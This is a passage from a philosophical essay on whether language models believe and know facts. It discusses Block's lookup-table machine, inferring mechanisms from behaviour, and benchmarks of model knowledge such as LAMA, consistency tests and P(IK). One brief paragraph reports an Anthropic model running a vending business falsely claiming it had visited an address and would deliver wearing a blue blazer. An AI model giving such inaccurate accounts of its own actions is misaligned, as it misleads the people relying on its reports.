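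The machine is like Evans's speaker who learned a hundred sentences one by one, but on a vastly larger scale. No part of it corresponds to the Eiffel Tower. If the tower were moved to Rome, the programmers would have to rewrite every conversation in which its location mattered, whereas a person would have to change only one belief.

### Replies to Block

An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, notes that a similar device would need more resources than the physical universe contains. Block answers that his opponents are trying to define intelligence, and one logically possible exception is enough to refute a definition. That seems right, but we can still use behaviour as evidence, because if no such machine can exist, no chatbot we talk to is one.

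Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, thought the task of intelligence was to avoid searches that grow exponentially with the length of a problem. A behaviourist could add this requirement to her definition of intelligence to exclude the machine. Block points out that she would then be judging intelligence partly by what happens inside a system, which is what he set out to show.

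*Behaviorism and psychologism*, an article about Block's argument, agrees that his machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to the nature of its linguistic behaviour rather than to its internal processes. A defender of this view has to find something wrong with what the machine says. The machine can't discuss this morning's news because its recording will be out of date, but neither could someone stranded on an island for 25 years, and Block would not call him unintelligent. The machine also has to stop when its tape runs out, but the programmers could make the tape long enough for a human lifetime.

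Pelczar accepts that such a machine has beliefs. In his version, a computer replaces your brain and controls your body by looking up signals from your senses in a huge set of spreadsheets. Each entry gives the signal to send to your muscles and the number of the spreadsheet to open next. You would behave exactly as before. Pelczar argues that our beliefs are whatever features of us are mainly responsible for behaviour like ours. He takes these features to be the ways the brain's outputs depend on its inputs, and the computer's outputs depend on its inputs in the same ways.

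David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson had objected that because everything in a machine of this kind is written down in advance, its earlier states don't shape its later ones in the way that a person's thoughts on Monday shape her thoughts on Tuesday. Pelczar replies that the machine's earlier states do shape its later ones, because which spreadsheet is open depends on which ones were open before. He also imagines a demon who wrote down every possible state of your brain before you were born and now consults his notebook to move your brain from each state to the next. Pelczar thinks you would still have your beliefs, so he concludes that writing a machine's states down in advance doesn't prevent it from having beliefs.

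The example seems weaker than he believes. The demon's notebook describes states of a brain, and each state may contain something about the Eiffel Tower that affects many different actions, whereas a spreadsheet only pairs signals with signals. So the example may show that a system can still have beliefs when it moves from one state to the next in an odd way, but not that it can have them without any internal organisation.

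Block's machine is a difficult case for interpretationists because we can predict its replies very well by ascribing Aunt Bertha's beliefs to it, and much more easily than by searching the tape. They could agree with Pelczar that the machine has beliefs. Or they could say that the beliefs that explain the replies belong to the programmers, as the thoughts on a photocopied page belong to its author. The second answer is more plausible, but it makes belief depend on where behaviour comes from as well as on what the behaviour is.

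Premise 1 is therefore safer as a claim about evidence. If a system behaves in every way like someone who knows where the tower is, it very probably doesn't work like Block's machine, so its behaviour can support the claim that it knows.

### Whether a model would sound like a believer anyway

Block's programmers wrote their machine's replies, and people wrote the text on which developers train language models. These writers had beliefs, so a good imitation of their writing would sound as if it came from someone with beliefs, whether or not the imitator had any. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely when the first is true than when the second is. If a model would sound like a believer either way, sounding like one is not evidence that it has beliefs.

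In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) applies a version of this objection to models' reports about themselves. Human writing is full of references to thoughts and feelings, so we should expect a model trained on it to refer to its own. This explains the reports well, and supposing that the model has feelings would add nothing to the explanation. Some of the reports are also plainly false. When Anthropic had a version of its model Claude run a vending machine business, the model claimed to have visited an address in person and said it would make deliveries in "a blue blazer and a red tie".

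The objection is much weaker for a statement about the Eiffel Tower. A model outputs the statement that the tower is in Paris because its training text included it, but people who have never been to France also learned this by reading, and they can still believe it. Shevlin notes that people acquire their concepts through physical and social contact with the world as well as through words, and someone might argue that belief requires such contact. But that would be a further claim about what belief is, and the fact that a model was trained on text doesn't establish it.

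To maintain the objection, a critic has to say that the model repeats sentences without having learned the facts. This more specific claim predicts particular mistakes. A model that only repeats what usually follows a question should answer incorrectly when someone changes a familiar question in a way that changes the answer.

In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon at the hospital says, "I can't operate, that boy is my son." The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, report that language models kept giving this answer even when the story said that the mother had died in the crash. The critic would predict this, but people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people who know the story of Noah answer too quickly and say "two".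 One such mistake suggests only that the model relied on a familiar pattern that time.

Success on a changed task can be evidence against the critic. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman 2025) describes an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave a GPT model 60 examples of colours, each pairing a name with the three numbers that computers use to specify a colour. The examples came from one part of the spectrum, and the model then had to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when the researchers paired numbers and names at random.

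The model might still have seen the correct pairs in its training text. So the researchers rotated the whole set, giving every colour the wrong numbers but keeping the distances and directions between colours the same. The model scored 36 per cent. It is unlikely to have read these pairs anywhere, so copying is a poor explanation for the result. The score is not impressive in itself, although the test was strict enough to count "wine" as wrong when the listed name was "dark red". The comparison with random pairs matters more because it suggests that the model used the relations between colours.

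A tester could do something similar with the Eiffel Tower. She could make up a hotel, which no training text would mention, tell an assistant that it stands across the river from the tower, and ask for a walking route from the hotel to the Louvre. A good route would show that the model had combined the new fact with information it already had about Paris, and would be better evidence of belief than any number of fluent sentences about the tower.

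### Inferring a mechanism from behaviour

The colour experiment also bears on the last step of the argument, because it uses behaviour to learn something about how a system works. We often do this with people. Suppose a pupil gets every question right in a multiplication test. She might have memorised the table up to 12 × 12, or she might be able to calculate. If she can also do 13 × 12, she hasn't only memorised the table. If she takes longer when the numbers have more digits, and her mistakes come from forgetting to carry, she is probably using the method that schools teach. It is even better evidence if she stops making those mistakes everywhere after one lesson on carrying.

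A pupil with a large enough table could imitate all this by pausing and making mistakes on purpose. But that explanation needs a separate assumption for each thing we observe, while the single assumption that the pupil is calculating explains them all.

Psychologists reason in the same way. People who study a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream" often confidently report that "sleep" was on it. Grzankowski and colleagues say that the dominant explanation is that each word activates related words in memory, so "sleep" becomes active without having appeared. Psychologists can reach this explanation without examining the brain. They would have learned less from perfect recall, because many kinds of memory could produce it.

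Response times can also be evidence of how someone does a task. People with aphantasia report having no mental images, yet do well on tasks in which they have to imagine rotating an object. Shevlin reports that they tend to be slower but more accurate than other people, which suggests that they use a different method. Brain studies support this, finding that they use visual networks less.

Even Block infers structure from evidence of this kind. He imagines a critic asking how he knows that people don't work like his machine, and replies that the evidence from experiments in any journal of cognitive psychology is "overwhelmingly against the string-searching idea".

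Errors have also revealed how language models work. Models used to have trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". Since a model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", it has no direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a problem with eyesight rather than with thinking. Yetman describes another case, in which McCoy and colleagues tested BERT, an early Google language model that did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used pairs in which the second sentence contained only words from the first but did not follow from it. For instance, "The guide photographed the tourist" doesn't follow from "The tourist photographed the guide". BERT failed, which suggested that it had been relying on shared words.

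Timing is less useful with language models, because a typical model runs through the same layers for every token, however hard the question. Psychologists also know much more about what their tests measure in people than in language models. In one test, a child finds a pencil in a sweet box and has to say what a friend would expect to find there. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues point out in *Large Language Models* (2023) that we know from experience what it is like to set aside our own belief in order to answer. It is far less clear what a language model does when it passes.

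Yetman goes further and argues that no behaviour can settle whether a system has an internal representation. He imagines that Maha is driving home when her partner asks her to collect the children from school. She has never driven to the school from where she is, but she arrives home with the children. She may have used a map, on her phone or in her head. But she may also have tried every road, or have a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school from anywhere in the neighbourhood. If she had failed, that wouldn't show that she had no map, since roadworks can stop a driver who has a perfect one.

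Observing more behaviour would help, however. If Maha reached the school directly from ten different places, she almost certainly didn't try every road. If she still managed it when someone had closed one of the right turns, the habit wouldn't explain it. Yetman accepts that tests like these can make an explanation highly implausible. Doubt remains about explanations that nobody has thought of, or that somebody has designed to fit the behaviour.

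### How much a model could store

There is a more general argument against one internal structure, a table that lists every input with its output. There are far too many inputs for each to have its own entry.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The number of different strings of 20 tokens is

50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³

or about 10⁹⁴. Yetman writes that language models have billions or trillions of parameters, which are the numbers that training sets, mainly weights. A model with a trillion parameters has 10¹². If each parameter could hold one entry, a complete table would need about 10⁸² times as many. A trillion entries would be enough for all 2.5 billion strings of two tokens, but not for all 125 trillion strings of three.

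This exaggerates the problem, because most of the strings are nonsense and nobody expects a sensible answer to them. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. He then supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. The table would still be 10¹⁸ times too big for the model using Miller's figure, but only a thousand times too big using Block's.

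For a single sentence, whether a model could list every sensible string depends on a guess about how many sensible choices writers have for each token. If they had four on average, there would be about 1.1 trillion sensible strings of 20 tokens, and a model with slightly more than a trillion parameters could just about list them. But the number grows very quickly with length. At four choices per token, there are about 10²⁴ sensible strings of 40 tokens, and many prompts are much longer. For an hour's conversation of a hundred sentences, Block's figure of 10¹⁵ strings per sentence gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

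Nobody can check a model's answers to all of these questions, but a random sample is enough. If a model relied on a table that covered half of the questions and got the rest wrong, its chance of answering 20 randomly chosen questions correctly would be about one in a million. A model that does well on large random samples of long, varied questions must therefore handle many different inputs by some shared process. This conclusion depends on the model's size as well as its behaviour, but it does not require examining the weights.

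The argument doesn't show what the shared process is. Some critics suggest that language models work like a looser kind of table, which puts similar inputs in the same group. Yetman gives the example of a program that translates English words into French by comparing pairs of letters. The program was never given the word "kitty", but it correctly translates it as "chaton" because "kitty" shares the pairs "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten". Yetman replies that such groups are stored representations of features of the input, so a system that works this way still uses representations. That may be right, but the program represents only how words are spelled and nothing about cats. It would presumably also translate "kitchen" as "chaton", since "kitchen" shares three pairs with "kitten" too.

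Yetman responds similarly to the writer Ted Chiang, who compared a language model to a blurry compressed image of the web. Yetman says that compression may be how a model forms representations. Whether or not he is right, a model's being too small to store every answer doesn't show that it has a representation of the Eiffel Tower, or that it has only one instead of several.

The argument also applies very little to short, common questions. "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" must occur many times on the web, and a model could easily have stored the answer to exactly those words. Yetman cites findings that models memorise more when they are larger and when a text appears more often in their training data. To learn anything about how a model handles the tower's location, a tester has to ask about it in ways nobody has written down before.

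### Proof and support

The original argument moves from "behaviour cannot prove a claim about parts" to something that sounds like "behaviour gives it no support", and these are very different. We can compare two hypotheses about a mechanism, A and B, with a standard rule of probability:

odds of A against B after a test = odds before the test × (probability of the result if A is true ÷ probability of the result if B is true)

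Suppose hypothesis A is that a network has one mechanism for the tower's location, and hypothesis B is that it has memorised separate sentences. The network has a 95 per cent chance of answering a newly worded question correctly if A is true, but only a 20 per cent chance if B is true, because it has to guess. If the answers are independent, ten correct answers to ten new wordings would multiply the odds in favour of A by nearly six million. That would be very strong evidence for A, though not proof.

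Now suppose hypothesis C is that the network prints "Paris" whenever a question contains "where" and "Eiffel". C predicts the same ten correct answers, so they don't distinguish A from C. Asking where Gustave Eiffel came from might, because C predicts "Paris" and the correct answer is Dijon. A tester can use this method on any rival hypothesis that predicts different behaviour in some situation she can create.

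If two mechanisms would behave identically in every possible situation, the fraction is always 1, so no test of behaviour will change the odds between them. We might still prefer one because it is simpler or because the other wouldn't fit in the machine. If such reasons don't decide between them, only evidence from inside the system can do so.

The argument therefore establishes only part of its conclusion. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish between mechanisms that would always behave alike, but it can provide evidence, sometimes very strong, for one mechanism over others that would behave differently. It best supports broad claims, such as that some shared process produces many of the answers. It is usually little help in working out which layers carry out the process or in what form they store a fact.

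The difference between claims about the whole system and claims about its parts is smaller for a representationalist than for an interpretationist. An interpretationist who has seen enough of the right behaviour can say that the assistant knows where the tower is and leave the mechanism open. A representationalist has to infer an internal state to support either kind of claim. The knowledge claim might even be harder to support, because it requires the state to guide the system as a belief would.

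### "It only predicts tokens"

Some critics of AI make the opposite mistake and conclude from a description of how a model works that it has no beliefs. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, for instance, claimed that whenever we prompt a model, we are really asking which word is most likely to come next, given the statistics of its training text. Van Dijk and colleagues illustrate his claim with the unfinished sentence "The capital city of the Netherlands is". On this view, we shouldn't credit a model that answers "Amsterdam" with knowing anything about the Netherlands. Van Dijk and colleagues reply that as models learn to predict words, they develop internal features, such as ones that reflect grammar or relations of meaning, without being directly trained to do so.

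According to *Deflating Deflationism*, token prediction makes beliefs superfluous only if the explanation in terms of tokens competes with the one in terms of beliefs, so that we can't accept both. The explanation in terms of tokens must also be the better one.

Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that mechanical explanations of behaviour compete with explanations that cite beliefs. A description of a woman's neurons can explain why she told a tourist to go to Paris, but most people don't conclude that she had no belief about where the Eiffel Tower was. Someone who says that a model "just multiplies matrices" would have to explain why the same reasoning doesn't rule out human beliefs. Token prediction also covers many different tasks. To predict the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a system has to solve a small problem in logic, and one way to do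 that is to reason.

The explanation in terms of tokens isn't clearly better either. It is simpler, because it doesn't mention beliefs, but simplicity decides between two explanations only if they are otherwise equally good. "It predicts tokens" would be just as true if the model had said that the tower was in Rome or had refused to answer. If we say that the model believes the tower is in Paris, we can predict what it will say about the nearest river. A critic might answer that the token explanation also lets us predict that a model will fail when we change a question slightly. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this prediction comes from a different hypothesis, that the model relies on superficial patterns. A model that predicts tokens might or might not rely on such patterns.

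Other critics say that a model's history rules out certain mental states, rather than making them unnecessary. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a model produces text without communicative intent or any representation of the reader's state of mind, because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model might learn to represent what people think by predicting what they write, or from human feedback on its replies. They leave open whether any model has done so, but the history alone doesn't rule it out.

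They accept that such arguments sometimes succeed. Reports of experience in the training text plausibly do explain a model's own reports completely, and this explanation competes with the explanation that the model really has experiences. Shevlin thinks timing is what separates this case from that of neurons and beliefs. Neurons and beliefs can both explain the same action because they describe the same system at the same time. Training is an earlier cause, and if it would have produced the reports whether or not the model had experiences, then experiences aren't needed to explain them.

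Shevlin shows how several descriptions of the same system can be true at once by using three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished in 1982. The computational level describes the task a system performs, the algorithmic level describes the steps it follows, and the implementational level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. When you judge that a room is cold, the task is to monitor temperature, the steps compare signals from sensors for warmth and cold, and nerve cells carry out the steps. None of these descriptions contradicts the others or shows that you don't feel cold.

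Lower levels can still matter. Shevlin notes that we apply some mental words only to systems that work in a certain way. For example, we say that aphantasics do imagery tasks without imagery, however well they do them. Other words have looser requirements. "Fly" is looser than "swim" in this way, since we say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim. Shevlin suggests that "belief" is one of the looser words. If Block is right about his machine, though, whether "belief" applies must depend partly on how a system works, because a description of how the machine works is enough to show that it believes nothing.

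Block's description has this effect because it gives the steps the machine follows to find its replies. "It predicts the next token" describes only the task, at Marr's computational level. A system could perform that task by searching a tape, by following crude rules about shared words, or by drawing on a stored fact about where the tower is. A critic who wants to show that a model has no beliefs has to say which of these methods the model uses.

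## How AI researchers define and measure what a model knows

AI researchers often need to count the facts a model knows, for instance to compare it with an older model. They use a test, which then usually serves as their definition of knowledge. The same model can count as knowing two thirds of a set of facts or less than a third, depending on how strict the test is.

### Filling in a blank

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) took facts from databases such as Wikidata and turned each into a sentence with a missing word. For example, the fact that Dante was born in Florence became "Dante was born in ___". They said that a model knows a fact if it fills in the blank correctly, and they called their collection of sentences LAMA.

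Their best model, BERT-large, ranked the right word first for 32.3 per cent of about 34,000 facts from Wikidata. A program that always gave the most common answer for each kind of fact, such as the same city for every birthplace, would have scored 22.0 per cent. BERT-large scored 74.5 per cent on facts that pair each subject with its own answer, such as capitals, where that program would have scored less than 2 per cent.

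The test marks some reasonable answers wrong. BERT-large output "dogs" instead of "dog" for what an English bulldog is, and "Labour" instead of "Labor" for an Australian politician's party. It gave Rome and Florence almost the same probability as the birthplace of the composer Francesco Conti, but Rome ranked first, so by this definition the model did not know that he was born in Florence.

Petroni and colleagues argue that their scores are a lower bound on what models know, because another wording might have got the right answer. But a score can also be too high. They acknowledge that BERT might only have learned which names tend to occur together. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) made the sentences harder by adding a negation or a misleading word, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". According to a review, *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual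 Language Models* (2021), changes like these made BERT's accuracy fall sharply, and BERT could guess some answers from superficial cues, such as an Italian birthplace from an Italian-sounding name.

A correct completion therefore supports neither a whole-system ascription nor a subsystem explanation. It shows only that the output was correct for that sentence.

### Rewording the question

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), Elazar, Kassner and colleagues tested whether models give the same answer when the wording changes. A model that completes "Homeland premiered on ___" with the name of a television channel should complete "Homeland originally aired on ___" with the same name. They collected 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact, and made the task easier by limiting the models to answers of the right kind.

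BERT-large was right 48.1 per cent of the time with LAMA's original wording. It got 65.7 per cent of the facts right on at least one wording, but only 29.5 per cent on every wording. A researcher who counts a fact as known when the model gets it right on at least one wording will therefore report more than twice as much knowledge as one who requires a correct answer on every wording.

Elazar and colleagues also measured consistency by comparing a model's answers, right or wrong, to every pair of wordings. If a model gives one answer to four wordings and another to a fifth, six of the ten pairs agree, and its consistency is 60 per cent. BERT-large scored 61.1 per cent. A program that always gave the most common answer would score 100 per cent, because its answer wouldn't change with the wording. It would also be right on every wording for 23.1 per cent of the facts, not far below BERT-large.

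Correct answers to many wordings of a question are better evidence that the system as a whole knows the answer than a single correct completion is. As with Budding's two networks, success on new wordings is some evidence of a mechanism shared across wordings, but it doesn't show what that mechanism is.

### Facts that follow from the answer

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) ask whether a model can know that the footballer Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it doesn't know that he lives in Miami. A stricter test would check such related facts too. Researchers have mostly used tests of this kind on models in which they have edited a fact, to see how far related facts change with it. Some have instead tried to make models more coherent by adding a "belief bank". This memory stores a model's earlier answers and helps keep new ones consistent with them, so any resulting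 coherence belongs to the model and its memory together.

It is not obvious which related facts a tester should include. Messi could play for Inter Miami and live somewhere else, so his address doesn't strictly follow from his club. A model can also get a related fact wrong because it lacks a different one. Someone who knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but thinks that Paris is in Belgium, will say that the tower is in Belgium. A fair test would check separately that the model knows where Paris is.

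With these precautions, questions about implied facts give better evidence of what the whole system knows than reworded questions do, because they test whether the model can use a fact and not only repeat it. They give less evidence about the model's parts, because the model might have stored the tower's city and country separately.

### Confidence and predicting success

A pupil may guess the right answer, but she usually can't tell which of her guesses are right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether language models can tell which of their own answers are right. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters.

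"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" first examines calibration. A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often it is right, so that about 70 per cent of the answers it gives a 70 per cent chance are correct. The largest models tested were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

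Calibration alone is not evidence of knowledge. A model that knew nothing about a subject would be perfectly calibrated on four-option questions if it gave every option a 25 per cent chance and the right answer was equally likely to be in any position.

Kadavath and colleagues also had the model answer a question and then judge whether its own answer was true. They called the probability it gave to "True" P(True). The model's accuracy was higher on questions where P(True) was above 50 per cent than on the full set, so it could to some extent separate its right answers from its wrong ones. This is behavioural evidence against lucky guessing, and it supports saying that the system as a whole knows the answers when they are also accurate.

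Their other measure, P(IK), is the probability that "I know" the answer, which the model estimates without seeing any proposed answer. The researchers added an output to the model and trained it to predict how often the model's answers to a question would be correct. If 12 out of 20 answers were right, for example, the ideal prediction would be 0.6. After training on trivia, the model could partly predict which questions about mathematics and computer code it would get right, but its probabilities for these were poorly calibrated.

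The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the model might have learned how hard questions are in general, rather than what it knows itself. To check this, they compared two models of similar ability that had been trained on different text. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, which suggests that the predictions don't depend only on general difficulty.

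P(IK) also rises when the prompt includes a document that helps to answer the question. It should rise if the aim is to predict success, but this means that P(IK) doesn't measure only what the model has stored. It also doesn't show which part of the model produces the answers, so it provides no subsystem explanation. And a model could do badly on this test without lacking knowledge, just as a nervous pupil who doubts every answer she gives may still know her capital cities.

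### Definitions since 2025

Researchers now usually ask models full questions and collect many answers to each. Some no longer assume that a model either knows a fact or doesn't. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) suggests that there may be no clear point at which a model has learned a fact, and measures how accuracy grows with the number of times the fact appeared in training.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, also treat knowledge as a matter of degree. They list plausible answers to a question, give each a score, and pair every correct answer with every incorrect one. The degree of knowledge is

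K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

They then average K over different wordings of the question, and a model knows the fact perfectly only if K is 1 for every wording. In their experiments, they used one wording for each fact because the method needs so much computation.

One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58. The answer is Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. They compared two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with four incorrect ones, making eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. When they scored each answer by how likely Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, was to produce it, the correct answer scored higher in three of the eight pairs, so K was 0.375. When they used the probability the model gave to each answer being true, K was 0.625.

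Gekhman and colleagues accept this result because they define knowledge relative to a way of scoring answers. Their definition also allows scores that use a model's internal activations. But a high K doesn't mean that a model will give the right answer. A correct answer can score higher than most wrong answers and still score lower than the one wrong answer that the model nearly always gives. We wouldn't normally say that someone who nearly always gives a wrong answer knows the right one.

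*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) separates encoding a fact from knowing it. The model is given a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the answer. In one task it continues the passage, and in another it answers a direct question added to the end. The model *encodes* the fact if it succeeds at either task. To *know* the fact, it has to answer four questions without the passage. For example, two questions ask in different words where Oasis played their first gig, and the other two ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

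If g(q) is the share of the model's gradable answers to q that are correct, E is the set of encoding tasks and Q is the set of four questions, then

encodes: g(q) > 0.5 for at least one q in E

knows: g(q) > 0.5 for every q in Q

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts, with eight answers to each question. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. But strong models such as these did not know 26 to 34 per cent when they had to answer at once, and 11 to 12 per cent when they could first work through the question in writing. Reversed questions were harder. Among the facts it encoded, GPT-5 succeeded on 74 per cent of reversed questions and 82.9 per cent of the others. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder for any model.

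The researchers found no significant difference in overall performance between questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's wording and questions in more natural language, though a model may still answer one wording of a question and fail another. Their definition of knowing supports saying that the system as a whole knows something, but only in a limited sense, because it requires correct answers across wordings and directions but not to questions about implied facts.

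*NaijaFacts* (2026) tests models on facts about Nigeria in Nigerian Pidgin, Yorùbá, Igbo and Hausa. The models' scores changed by at most two percentage points when they answered in English instead of the language of the question. The paper concludes that the models lacked the facts, and did not merely have trouble expressing them.

That conclusion is safer for some models than for others, because the questions stayed in the Nigerian languages and a model might not have understood them. On facts about Britain and the United States, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 did almost as well in the Nigerian languages as in English. Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 scored 28 to 32 points lower than in English, a drop of about two thirds. When these weaker models get a question about Nigeria wrong in Hausa, they may have the fact but be unable to retrieve it in that language.

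### From right answers to stored facts

All these tests can measure a model's answers without looking inside it, but researchers often describe the results as findings about what the model has stored. Petroni and colleagues define knowing as filling in blanks, but their conclusion refers to "the knowledge present in the weights". When no wording produced the right answer, Elazar and colleagues took this as evidence that much of the knowledge they tested "is not stored in these models". *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) describes LAMA as measuring "factual knowledge stored in LMs through prompting".

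The same step appears in recent work. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) proposes measuring the probability a model assigns to "Paris", "London" and "Berlin" after "The capital of France is". According to the paper, a higher probability for "Paris" than for the other two would "indicate that the model has encoded the relevant factual association".

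It is sometimes reasonable to infer from a model's answers that it stores certain information. If a model has no search tool and gives an answer that is hard to guess and not in the prompt, its weights must contain enough information to produce that answer. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that are hard to guess and stopped the models from reasoning in writing, so their test of encoding supports this inference. The conclusion is about parts of the system, but it is very weak, because it leaves open whether the information is in one place and whether the same mechanism produces the answer in other contexts.

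*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) says that a model has latent knowledge of a biomedical term if at least one of 50 sampled answers gives the term's correct identifier. It treats this as a sign of how strongly the fact is "represented in the model's parameters". An identifier is a long code, so a lucky guess is unlikely. The test would be less reliable for facts that are easier to guess. If a question had 50 possible answers and a model picked one at random each time, it would be right at least once in 50 attempts about 64 per cent of the time.

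It is riskier to infer from a model's failure that it has not stored a fact. In experiments by Calderon and colleagues, models often failed questions about facts they could reproduce when they saw the original passage. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters completed 64 of 200 factual sentences correctly. The paper calls this 32 per cent rate a lower bound, because a model may know a fact but continue the sentence in some other way.

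### Five philosophical definitions as tests

Fierro and colleagues turned to philosophy for better definitions of knowledge. They worked out how to test a language model against five accounts: the traditional account of knowledge as justified true belief, and four drawn from the philosophers Crispin Sartwell, Timothy Williamson, Linda Zagzebski and J. L. Austin.

| Account | When a model knows something | Proposed test |
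|---|---|---|
| True belief (Sartwell) | It is true, and the model believes it, believes everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it | Measure the model's confidence in the claim, in what follows from it and in claims that conflict with it |
| Justified true belief | It is true, and the model believes it with a justification | Measure confidence, then trace the belief to training text that states it or check the model's reasoning |
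| Knowledge as basic (Williamson) | It is in the model's "knowledge bank" | Check that the model says it, or find a component that holds what the model knows |
| Intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | It is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth | Show that the model relies on sources it can recognise as reliable |
| Predictive accuracy (Austin) | The model believes it, and the belief leads to correct predictions on relevant matters | Test relevant consequences and require most of the answers to be right |

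This version of Sartwell's account is too strict for people. To believe the axioms of arithmetic, a person would have to believe every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has proved yet. Austin's account is more realistic because it considers only relevant consequences and allows some mistakes. Researchers can test both accounts from a model's outputs, and both support ascribing knowledge to the system as a whole.

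Zagzebski's account also concerns the whole system, but it depends on why the system believes something. Fierro and colleagues suggest using internal evidence to distinguish recalling a fact from guessing it, and they consider how to test for virtue an open question. A claim about the whole system would then depend on what happened inside it, as it does on Dennett's account of reasons.

The knowledge bank is a doubtful reading of Williamson, who denies that mental states are things inside a person. Under this reading, whether we can say that a whole system knows something would also depend on finding a particular component, and Fierro and colleagues knew of nobody who had identified one. If saying something is instead enough to know it, then knowledge is no different from assertion. Fierro and colleagues recommend using the other definitions.

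### The platypus

Fierro and colleagues tried their tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Its output included the claims that platypuses are mammals and that they have fur, as mammals do, but also that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. The last two claims together imply that platypuses are not mammals, which contradicts the first.

By Sartwell's standard, the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals, because it believes something that contradicts this. It does know this by the standard of justified true belief, because when the researchers asked for a step-by-step explanation, it said that platypuses are warm-blooded, have hair or fur, produce milk and belong to a group of mammals that lay eggs. According to Fierro and colleagues, the model also counts as knowing this on Austin's account, because most mammals don't lay eggs.

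They do not apply Zagzebski's account to the example. On one reading of Williamson, saying something is enough to count as knowing it, so the model would know. To apply the other reading, someone would have to find the knowledge bank.

The verdict on Sartwell's account depends on what "mammals do not lay eggs" meant in the model's answer. It may be a generalisation that allows exceptions, as when people say that birds fly while knowing that penguins do not. The model's longer explanation supports this reading, since it describes platypuses as differing from "most other mammals" in laying eggs. A tester could ask the model whether any mammals lay eggs. If it answered that none do, that answer would contradict what it said about platypuses.

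The other two verdicts are also open to question. The model gave its explanation in reply to a different prompt, so the explanation may not be why it said "yes" when the researchers asked only whether platypuses are mammals. Being right about most mammals seems a poor excuse when the question is about platypuses, which are one of the exceptions.

### What philosophers and computer scientists think

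Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. They asked whether language models have knowledge now and whether they could have it in theory.

| | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Models know now | 11% | 34% |
| Models do not know now | 54% | 31% |
| Models could know in theory | 24% | 55% |
| Models could not know in theory | 33% | 21% |

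About a third of each group gave neither answer to the question about current models. Respondents could also say that they were undecided, that the question was too unclear, or that there was no fact of the matter.

The two groups disagreed partly about what knowledge is. Respondents read a story in which a scientist proves that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, then rated statements based on the five definitions. About half of the computer scientists agreed with the statement based on true belief, while about half of the philosophers disagreed with it. The statement based on intellectual virtue won agreement from 62 per cent of philosophers and 57 per cent of computer scientists, although that definition is one of the hardest to turn into a test. Austin's account is close to what AI researchers do in practice, but 60 per cent of the philosophers rejected the statement based on it.

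These figures are a rough guide at best. The researchers recruited volunteers through mailing lists and their own contacts, so the respondents may not be typical of either profession. The percentages for computer scientists come from about 38 people, and even in a random sample of that size, a figure of 34 per cent could easily be off by 15 points. The statements also simplified the definitions. The one for true belief left out the requirement to believe what follows, and the one for Austin's account used the word "useful", which some respondents may have taken to mean that all knowledge must serve a practical goal. The survey dates from 2024 or earlier, so its question about what models know "now" refers to the models of that time.

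## Whether a model's answers, inferences and actions fit together

AI researchers mostly test a model's knowledge by asking it questions and marking the answers. But if an assistant as a whole believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the belief should also guide the routes it plans, the tickets it buys and the bets it takes. Evans's rat lacks this kind of integration, and several recent studies test whether language models have it.

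### What a test has to vary

A tester can start by rewording a question to see whether an assistant is reacting to particular words. She can then change the task, for example by asking for a walk that passes the tower or a list of landmarks in Italy. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) treats consistent answers about neighbouring facts as evidence that a belief is structured. The tester can also raise the stakes by saying that the user will lose the price of a flight if the answer is wrong, or give the assistant access to a booking site to see whether it acts on what it says.

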